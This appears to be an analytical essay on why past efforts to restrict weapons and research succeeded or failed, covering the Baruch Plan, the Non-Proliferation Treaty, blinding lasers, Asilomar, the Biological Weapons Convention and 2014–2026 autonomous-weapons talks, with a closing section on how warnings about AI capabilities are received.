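American officials did little detailed work on international control until after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. That November Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, proposed introducing control in three stages. First, a UN agency would spread basic scientific knowledge. UN inspectors would then gradually gain access to materials and factories, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the question.

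A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, produced a much more detailed American plan in March 1946. Oppenheimer wrote most of it. He and his colleagues did not believe inspection alone would work, because inspectors would have to catch governments misusing factories they were allowed to run. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own every uranium mine and every dangerous factory. Anyone who found a government running its own uranium mine would then know it was breaking the agreement, whatever it said the uranium was for.

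Governments could still run nuclear power stations under licence. The authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. It would also spread its own factories among several countries, so that no single country would have all of them if the system collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and changed its plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. He left mining and refining to private industry, added penalties, and wanted to end the power of any permanent member of the UN Security Council to veto decisions on atomic matters. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

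| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an international body would control | All uranium and thorium mines, refineries and dangerous factories; it would license and inspect power stations | Only activities that could endanger world security; it would license or inspect the rest | No mines or factories; one committee would arrange the exchange of information and another would oversee compliance |
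| When the United States would give up its bombs | Last, after handing over information and factories in stages; no date for ending production | After a survey of raw materials, and once controls and penalties were working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Penalties | None specified | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack | Each country would set penalties in its own law |
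| Veto | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that Oppenheimer and his colleagues relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, not on immediate punishment. Baruch thought this was too weak and wanted to stop countries from vetoing punishment in the Security Council, but that would have achieved little. As the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without asking the Security Council.

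In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority meant little, because no system of control could work without the Soviet Union. By then the American and Soviet governments had both come to see the talks mainly as propaganda. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its first bomb. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

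### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that the American terms were unfair. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2025 that the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The order of the plan's steps supports this view. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, and the United States could then have left the agreement with that information and all of its bombs. Wallace warned Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both first.

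The unfair terms explain why the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan, but not why it offered nothing more workable. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed within three months, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council action if it was later caught cheating. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe the Soviet government expected the United States to refuse.

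Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on secrecy, domestic politics and growing hostility. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said after November 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them and others from challenging Groves effectively. Officials who expected a long monopoly had less reason to give it up in negotiations.

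Secrecy also hid how weak the monopoly was. In January 1946 American military planners based a war plan on having 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

Domestic politics helped put Baruch in charge. Scientists who might have improved his plan were busy fighting over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy at home. In February 1946 news of Soviet atomic spies turned many Americans against sharing anything, and disputes over eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey made the American and Soviet governments trust each other less. But Zaidi and Dafoe do not think better policymaking would have saved the talks. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

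Stalin may also have been unwilling to accept any deal. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A retired diplomat's memory is weak evidence by itself, but Stalin's spending supports it. By one historian's estimate, the Soviet atomic programme cost more than the American one, although the war had devastated the Soviet economy.

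Even a more cooperative Soviet leader would have had reason to fear inspection. To reassure the United States, inspectors would have had to locate the Soviet atomic sites, which American bombers could then have attacked. Some American generals and journalists argued for such an attack in the late 1940s. Stalin's ambition and the unfairness of the terms both gave him reasons to refuse, so it is difficult to separate their effects. The terms probably made it easier for him to refuse, but his determination to have a bomb best explains why no other plan would have succeeded either.

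### Was 1946 a missed opportunity?

The most specific alternative was for Truman to offer the Acheson-Lilienthal plan unchanged. The plan was public by the spring of 1946, so people knew of this option. Acheson objected to Baruch's position on the veto at the time, so this criticism does not depend on hindsight.

The alternative was much less feasible. In September 1945 polls, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, so a treaty would have been hard to get through the Senate. Denaturing did not work well enough to make reactor fuel safe, as other scientists pointed out soon after the plan became public. Above all, the Soviet Union would have had to let an international authority own mines and factories on its territory.

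Success also depended on too many uncertain steps. Suppose, generously, that the Senate had a 50% chance of approving the treaty, that Stalin had a 10% chance of accepting it if the Senate did, and that the system then had a 50% chance of lasting ten years. The chance of success would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Even if everything except Stalin's acceptance were certain, it would be only 10%. These figures are guesses, but they show why a better American plan would not have helped much unless it changed Stalin's mind.

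Zaidi and Dafoe suggest several circumstances in which control might have succeeded, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or military equality between the United States and the Soviet Union. American officials could not have arranged most of these. They could have ordered a preventive attack, but they had few bombs, did not know where many Soviet sites were, and would probably have started a general war in Europe. So the claim that a better offer in 1946 would probably have prevented the arms race fails.

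Bohr's proposal was a slightly more plausible missed opportunity. Ord points out that telling Stalin about the bomb in 1944 would have done little harm, because Soviet spies were already sending him its secrets. Roosevelt and Churchill did not know how much the spies had taken, though American officials had begun to discover atomic espionage in 1943. Being frank with Stalin might have reduced Soviet mistrust, but it would not have given him a reason to do without a bomb, and Ord is unsure how much it would have helped prevent the Cold War.

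### The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

Governments eventually agreed to limit nuclear weapons, but with a less ambitious aim. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament but accepted no deadline. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return could get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

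The two superpowers' interests had changed. Both now had large arsenals, so neither had to accept permanent inferiority, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American defense secretary Robert McNamara warned that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that the cost of acquiring them might fall by a factor of two to five. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping others.

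More countries had to refrain from building nuclear weapons than in 1946, but they did not all have to agree at once. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other countries had ratified it. China and France did not join until 1992. A disarmament agreement could not have left out a nuclear power so easily, because the countries giving up their bombs would have been defenseless against that power.

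Inspection was also easier to accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that members without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian sites to bombs. The treaty does not require it to inspect the nuclear powers, so the Soviet Union could join without revealing its military sites. As RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues, governments chose the measures that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones. Iraq, for example, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member.

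Of the eight countries McNamara named, China, India, Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden did not. The treaty is probably part of the reason, but Australia, Japan and West Germany also had American protection, and McNamara had said only that the eight might acquire weapons.

### The six case questions

Szilard's campaign needs two columns because its early and later results were so different.

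| Case question | Chain reaction, 1939 | Graphite and plutonium, 1940 | International control, 1944–46 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warning | Yes | Yes | Yes, though American leaders expected a long monopoly | Yes |
| Interest in restraint | Mixed: Fermi gave in, the Paris team wanted to publish | Yes, among the American physicists | Probably not for Stalin; weak for the United States | Yes for the superpowers and most others |
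| Number of parties needed | Too many: any capable laboratory could publish | Few, but only until others made the same discoveries | Few | Many, but they could join one at a time |
| Terms acceptable to rivals | No: whoever waited could lose the credit | Yes, among the American physicists | No | Mostly: some countries called the treaty unfair and stayed out |
| Compliance that can be checked | No: a published article cannot be recalled | No: spies went undetected | No: the Soviet Union would not accept the necessary inspectors | Partly: inspectors could miss secret sites |
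| Bearable cost at that date | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for most |

Szilard asked physicists for much the same thing in 1939 and 1940, to withhold their results, but he had more success in 1940. In 1939 several laboratories could make the crucial measurement, and the Paris team expected to get credit for publishing it. In 1940 he asked Fermi and Turner each to withhold a result that few others had. The number of laboratories may not explain the whole difference, because the war had also begun by the time Turner agreed, which made the danger of helping Germany more obvious.

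The 1946 talks failed even though they involved few essential parties, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 involved many and did much better. Having few parties therefore does not guarantee success, and if the treaty counts as a success, it is not necessary either. The bigger change was in the terms offered to rivals. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up its chance of a bomb while the United States still had one, but the treaty let both countries keep theirs.

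## When have weapons or research been restricted before widespread use?

Restrictions that come before widespread use, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, require governments or scientists to give up an ability whose value nobody has measured yet. Attempts at such restrictions have produced agreements on blinding lasers, genetic engineering and biological weapons, although the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons agreement from the start. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 and still have no treaty.

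### Blinding laser weapons

Armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and train soldiers. A laser strong enough to disable a tank's optical sensors can also burn the retina of someone looking through the tank's sights, and surgeons usually cannot repair the damage. Roughly thirty countries took a military interest in lasers from the 1960s on, but few built weapons meant to damage eyes. By 1995 the US Army had a prototype that soldiers could mount on a rifle, and a Chinese state company was offering a heavier weapon, the ZM-87, for export.

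Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the idea in 1989 and held four meetings of experts on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. It tried to persuade governments privately rather than shame them in public. Human Rights Watch later added public pressure by publicising the American programmes.

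The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers. Some officers thought that blinding an enemy was kinder than killing him, and the armed forces worried about losing their rangefinders and targeting lasers. In September 1995 the defense secretary, William Perry, announced that American forces would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the Army cancelled its prototype soon afterwards. Public criticism and the worry that other countries would use cheap lasers against American pilots probably both contributed.

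The wording of the ban also mattered. France and Germany wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding as a method of war, whatever laser a soldier used. The United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind, and the American version prevailed in a closed meeting.

Governments adopted the ban on blinding laser weapons in October 1995 as the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. Members may not use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. They may still develop and store such weapons, use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, and attack optical equipment. The protocol does not cover blindness that results as a side effect, and nobody inspects members for compliance.

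No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since then. The protocol and the campaign behind it clearly changed American conduct, because the Army gave up a weapon it had been preparing to buy. It is harder to show that they prevented great harm. A laser needs a line of sight, and a soldier who can see an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him, so blinding lasers might have remained rare anyway.

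### Recombinant DNA

In a recombinant DNA experiment, a scientist joins DNA from two organisms and puts the result into a cell that will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him and objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a method simple enough for many other laboratories to use.

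In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that bacteria would copy. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

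In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with a rule that the precautions for each experiment should match its estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. The British biologist Sydney Brenner also urged a biological precaution, the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists struggled to agree, but lawyers had told them the evening before the vote that courts might hold them liable for an accident.

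The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and a list of forbidden experiments. The guidelines bound everyone who received NIH money, including most of the leading American laboratories, and companies followed them voluntarily. No inspectorate comparable to those in arms control enforced them, but scientists work in groups, publish their methods and depend on grants. In 1977 it came out that a group at the University of California, San Francisco had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it.

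The danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. In one series of tests, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious there than in the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s and had exempted most experiments within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Berg continued to defend it, since nobody in 1974 had the evidence to rule out an accident.

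Asilomar therefore changed scientists' conduct, but it probably averted little harm. Berg still has the stronger case that it was sensible, because most laboratories lost only months, and the tests that later justified relaxing the rules took place in the containment the rules required. But Asilomar is weak evidence that scientists would accept a long or permanent restriction, because Berg had asked only for a delay and every competing laboratory was delayed too.

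The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was secretly setting up a programme to use the new genetics for war.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them unreliable, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help weaker countries. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It took effect in March 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its depositaries.

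Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the means of delivering them in war. The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, even though the culture may be the same. The treaty set up no inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself there.

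Soviet leaders created Biopreparat in the early 1970s. It looked like a civilian pharmaceutical concern, but its main purpose was to develop biological weapons, and together with military institutes it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little firm evidence about the wider programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

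The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but did not change its conduct. The United States did destroy its biological weapons, but the treaty deserves little of the credit because Nixon had already decided to destroy them. Some former members of the Soviet programme said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The convention did not provide for inspections, so neither side could have proved that it was complying.

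The convention still has some value, since almost every country has joined and none openly claims a right to these weapons. But negotiations to add verification, which began in 1995, failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the proposed inspections would not catch a determined cheater and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

### Autonomous weapons

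Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have existed for decades. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars that it finds by itself. Advances in AI let engineers give the same ability to many more weapons, and let those weapons look for vehicles or people.

Governments took up lethal autonomous weapons within the CCW, the convention that had produced the laser ban. The members authorised talks in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts each year from 2014 to 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). A formal expert group began work in 2017. In 2023 the members told it to write elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature" (mandate reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 2025), so the group could describe rules without deciding whether they would be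 binding. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

Support for a treaty grew quickly in the last year of this work. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft in September 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and more than 70 by August 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The ICRC counted 163 states that supported a General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument.

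The CCW's review conference of November 2026 failed to open negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed them, but the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)). After arguing through the night, the members agreed early on 21 November to spend two more years developing an instrument. The expert group will recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

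Meanwhile, autonomous weapons are reaching the battlefield. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* mentions concern about autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes campaigners who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some places but are not yet widespread. War does not always turn a government against limits on such weapons. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

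The ICRC said that "an opportunity has been missed". It had in mind a specific, well-known alternative that seven governments had set out in writing before the conference. But that alternative was hardly feasible there, because nobody had found a way to obtain Russia's consent. More plausibly, the roughly 100 countries that want binding rules missed an opportunity to begin negotiating elsewhere without the opponents. Some observers and former military officials now urge governments to prepare for such talks, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

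### Why the landmine campaign is hard to copy

Supporters of weapons bans have left CCW negotiations before. In 1996, CCW members adopted only weak limits on anti-personnel landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to a separate process, in which a two-thirds majority could make decisions and opponents could only observe. They agreed on a complete ban within 14 months. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that both campaigns left after a single failure in the CCW, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for ten years.

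Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, examined whether the strategies used against blinding lasers and landmines would work against autonomous weapons. They compared how campaigners described each weapon, whom they recruited and lobbied, and where governments negotiated. They also cited cluster munitions as another case in which negotiations moved to a different forum. Recruiting and lobbying looked similar in all the campaigns and seemed to help. The problems lay in how campaigners described autonomous weapons and where governments negotiated over them.

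The injuries from blinding lasers and landmines are easy to picture. Doctors could describe them, and photographs of landmine victims led people to see a military device as a humanitarian disaster. An autonomous weapon leaves no characteristic wound, and from the outside it may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. The name "killer robots" attracts attention but also makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which helps governments that call regulation premature.

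Autonomy is also a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that operators may be able to switch on and off. A government can ban all anti-personnel mines and count the ones it destroys, but it cannot easily list all the weapons that might one day choose their own targets. The legal argument against landmines is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. Campaigners said landmines were indiscriminate because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. They have said the same of autonomous weapons, but better software might eventually distinguish the two as well as a human soldier does.

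Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended arguing that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, an objection that would still apply if the software improved. They wanted campaigners to seek a positive duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, and to spend less effort defining which weapons to forbid. They also advised against leaving the CCW yet, because only 30 of its members supported a ban in 2020 and no influential government was leading the effort as Canada and Norway had led earlier ones. They suggested using majority votes within the CCW, which decides by consensus out of tradition, though the treaty does not strictly require it.

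Their advice about the description still looks sound, but their reason for staying in the CCW has weakened. The number of supporters has more than tripled without producing a treaty, because the consensus rule lets a few opponents block one. Majority voting would remove that obstacle, but governments that block a treaty would presumably try to block a change in the voting rule too.

Rosert and Sauer compared two earlier campaigns that both succeeded, so their comparison cannot show whether failed campaigns used the same methods. They also say they cannot rank the components by importance. A treaty without the main drone makers might also be fragile. The landmine ban discouraged even some countries that never joined it, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began withdrawing from it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

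### Enough transparency, but not too much

Governments make few agreements to limit weapons, even when the weapons waste everyone's money, and campaigns do not explain why. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is monitoring. Inspections have to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but they may also show a rival where to attack. Stalin had reason to fear this when he rejected the Baruch Plan.

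Their mathematical model has one government that may secretly arm and another that monitors it. Suppose a secret attempt has a chance λ of succeeding in a given period, and monitoring has a chance τ of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Arming costs k and would bring the cheater a gain of G compared with being caught and punished. The agreement creates a total benefit S, which the other side can use as a reward for compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, an agreement can hold only if

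[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

With invented values of λ = 10%, S = 20, k = 1 and G = 80, monitoring has to catch at least 28% of unfinished attempts. If the weapon is twice as valuable (G = 160), this minimum transparency rises to 72%. Transparency also has a maximum, above which the monitoring side learns so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. If that maximum were 50%, an agreement would be possible for the first weapon but not for the second.

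Governments can sometimes get enough information to monitor an arms agreement from satellites, spies and newspapers, without the other side's cooperation. Coe and Vaynman call this kind of agreement a closed deal. The naval treaties between the world wars were closed deals, because nobody could build a battleship unnoticed. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

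Open arms agreements add inspections, which can expose military secrets. The first round of American-Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles, in the early 1980s, made no progress on a proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections, which the Americans eventually decided were too great a risk to their own secrets. In the second round, the negotiators limited the inspections. A sensor at one factory could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

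In Iraq, no level of inspection was acceptable to both sides. Saddam Hussein had ended his weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspections of his palaces and his security service. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and American intelligence had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

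The theory fits some of the four cases better than others. It easily accounts for blinding lasers, because with the same invented numbers, any gain of 30 or less needs no monitoring. However, the model treats a weapon's value as fixed, but the ICRC spent years persuading governments that blinding lasers were not worth having.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest counterexample to the theory that governments won't sign an arms agreement if the inspections needed to detect cheating would expose their secrets. Detecting a secret biological weapons programme would have required intrusive laboratory inspections of this kind, but governments signed anyway. The United States could sign because it had already given up the weapons and would have lost little by complying alone. The theory does explain what followed, including the Soviet cheating and the two objections the United States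 raised in 2001, so it may be better at predicting which agreements governments keep than which ones they sign.

The theory correctly predicts that there would be no treaty on autonomous weapons so far, since checking compliance would mean examining a rival's targeting software. However, the talks have hardly reached verification. Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop the weapons, and their opposition to limits can explain the lack of a treaty without the inspection problem. The theory's reasoning also applies to recombinant DNA, even though that case involved scientists and their funders rather than hostile armies. University scientists expected to publish their methods anyway, so they had little to fear from openness.

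### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Some technologies make this problem worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies them by two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might see. The paper examines 24 technologies and counts some more than once because they changed over time, for a total of 29 episodes.

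| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to distinguish | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, aircraft, laser weapons |
| Military and civilian versions hard to distinguish | Modest prospects: nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones, space systems since 1970, biotechnology since 1953 |

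Space technology went from being among the easiest technologies to restrict to being among the hardest. In the 1960s an observer could tell most scientific satellites from military ones, and in 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both militaries and businesses depended on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet side wanted the American space shuttle banned as a weapon.

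The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to freeze long-range missiles in 1964, when military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but they agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe think this agreement became possible because missiles were moved into underground silos, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened in the same few years and each would have made cheating easier to detect, so their effects are hard to separate.

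Vaynman and Volpe count laser weapons as easy to distinguish from civilian lasers, and the 1995 protocol fits their prediction that governments would rely on their own intelligence gathering. But the protocol distinguishes between two military uses, blinding a gunner and disabling his sights, and one laser may do both. Their classification does not measure how clear that distinction is. Governments did not need a clear physical distinction because they based the rule on what the weapon was designed to do.

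The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in their worst group, and they treat it as support for the theory because its lack of verification made it flawed. That is reasonable if the theory is about how well agreements work, but if an absent treaty and a flawed one both support it, only a well-verified treaty could count against it. Asilomar also shows that biotechnology was not inherently impossible to restrain. While the Soviet Union was ignoring the convention, biologists in many countries kept to limits on related experiments, probably because they were not preparing for war with each other.

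Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the worst group for arms control and expect military AI to belong there too, though they do not treat autonomous weapons as a separate technology. Proving that a system is civilian might require access deep into its software, which could expose details of other weapons and products. They suggest that governments limit behaviour instead, since others can observe what a weapon does. However, violations would be discovered only after the damage was done. The ICRC's current proposals include such a limit, a ban on systems that directly target people, though after an attack it may still be hard to prove whether a person or a program chose the target.

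Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that technology is not the whole explanation. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible (New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*). Russia's admission in 1992 is a possible example. Biotechnology had become no easier to inspect, but Yeltsin had just replaced the Soviet leadership, and that September he agreed to let American and British experts visit suspected sites. The visits stopped within a few years.

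### Desirability and feasibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviewed past attempts to limit weapons. They concluded that success depends on whether governments want a limit and whether they can make it work. Governments are more likely to want a limit when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. A limit is more workable if its terms are clear, governments can comply, others can check that they do, and few countries have to take part.

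This approach explains the ban on blinding lasers better than either theory of monitoring does. The weapon seemed horrible, its military value was small, and armies could keep the other lasers they cared about. The approach also explains why autonomous weapons are difficult to restrict. Armies value a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, people disagree about whether it is worse than a missile, and it is unclear which weapons a ban would cover.

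This approach explains biological weapons less well. They were as horrible as any weapon, and Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them, so a ban should have been desirable. Soviet leaders evidently judged their value differently. Analysts can say afterwards that the weapons were more valuable to the Soviet Union, but its signing of the ban in 1972 suggested the opposite. Forecasting with this approach requires some evidence of what governments want other than what they say or sign.

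The pause in recombinant DNA research had little to do with military value, since nobody was proposing a weapon. The experiments had very high scientific value, but biologists still waited because they expected to resume soon.

### The six case questions

| Case question | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Autonomous weapons, 2014–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
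| Usable warning | Yes | Yes, though the danger was smaller than feared | Yes | Yes |
| Interest in restraint | Yes, once the United States changed its position | Yes, for most leading biologists | Yes for the United States and Britain, no for the Soviet Union | No for Russia, the United States and Israel if rules are binding |
| Number of parties needed | Few had such weapons | Few laboratories at first | Few large programmes, but many countries could start one | Many, and increasing |
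| Terms acceptable to rivals | Yes | Yes: all waited together | Yes on paper | No |
| Compliance that can be checked | Partly: widespread use would show in injuries, secret development would not | Partly: through publications, colleagues and grants | No | No agreed method |
| Bearable cost at that date | Yes | Yes | Yes for the United States; the Soviet Union refused to bear it | No, in the opponents' view |
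| Result | Restraint has largely held | Conduct changed, then the NIH relaxed the rules | Soviet conduct did not change | Talks continue until 2028 |

All four columns have the same answer on warning, so a lack of warning cannot explain the different results. The legal form of the restriction cannot explain them either, since biologists followed Berg's letter, which had no legal force, while the Soviet Union violated a treaty it had helped to write.

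None of the four had formal inspection, so inspection doesn't explain why some succeeded and others failed either. The laser ban held without inspectors, so verification isn't always necessary, at least for a weapon that offers little reason to cheat. The biological weapons treaty also had no inspectors, but one member badly wanted the weapons, and the others learned of its cheating about fifteen years too late.

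Both successes required little sacrifice. Armies gave up a minor weapon, and biologists gave up some time. They are therefore weak evidence that governments or companies would give up something they value highly. They better support trying to restrict only the parts of a technology that its owners can do without. American officials accepted a ban on blinding lasers once it left their other lasers unrestricted. Similarly, a rule against autonomous weapons that target people might be easier to obtain than one that also covers weapons aimed at radars and missiles.

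## Why do warnings about AI capabilities lead to action in some cases and not in others?

Almost every attempt at restraint described so far began with a usable warning, but people acted on only some of these warnings. Political scientists use the term "warning-response gap" for cases where people who could act against a danger learn of it in time and still do nothing. AI developers also received warnings, in 2026, and responded at very different speeds.

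### What makes officials receptive

George and Holl trace part of the gap to receptivity, the readiness of officials to take a warning seriously. They draw on laboratory experiments in which people try to pick out a faint signal against background noise. People notice the signal more readily when it is stronger or there is less noise, but also when they expect it and when noticing it brings them a reward rather than a penalty. Officials are in a similar position, because accepting a warning may mean reopening a settled policy, asking for money or admitting a mistake, and they can put all of that off if they find a reason to doubt the warning.

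George and Holl also give more specific reasons for inaction, and each has a likely counterpart in AI.

| Reason for inaction | With a possible war | With an AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Low perceived stakes | The country is small and far away | The incident did no lasting damage |
| Ambiguity | Troops may be gathering for an exercise | A model may have passed a test by luck |
| Weak theory | Nobody can reliably say which tense countries will go to war | Nobody can reliably say how much damage a test score implies |
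| False alarms | Earlier predictions of war did not come true | Earlier models that worried their makers, such as GPT-2, did little harm |
| Overload | Several crises compete for attention | New models and incident reports arrive every week |
| Fear of deeper involvement | A few observers may lead to an army | A short pause may lead to a long one |

Several of these reasons are sensible. A government that acted on every warning would soon run out of money and public patience. It is less sensible to doubt a warning because believing it would have unwelcome consequences, since those consequences have no bearing on whether the warning is true.

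### The warnings before the Korean War

American intelligence officers had reports of a coming invasion months before North Korea attacked the South on 25 June 1950. On 10 March General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence staff in Tokyo passed on a report that the North would invade in June. Two weeks later the staff judged a war that spring or summer unlikely. On 19 June the CIA estimated that North Korean forces could capture Seoul, the southern capital, in a short campaign, but did not predict that they would try.

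Warnings of an invasion were hard to distinguish from noise because the two Koreas had fought along their border through much of 1949 and no invasion had followed earlier reports of one. Officials also assumed that Moscow controlled North Korea and would not risk a general war over it.

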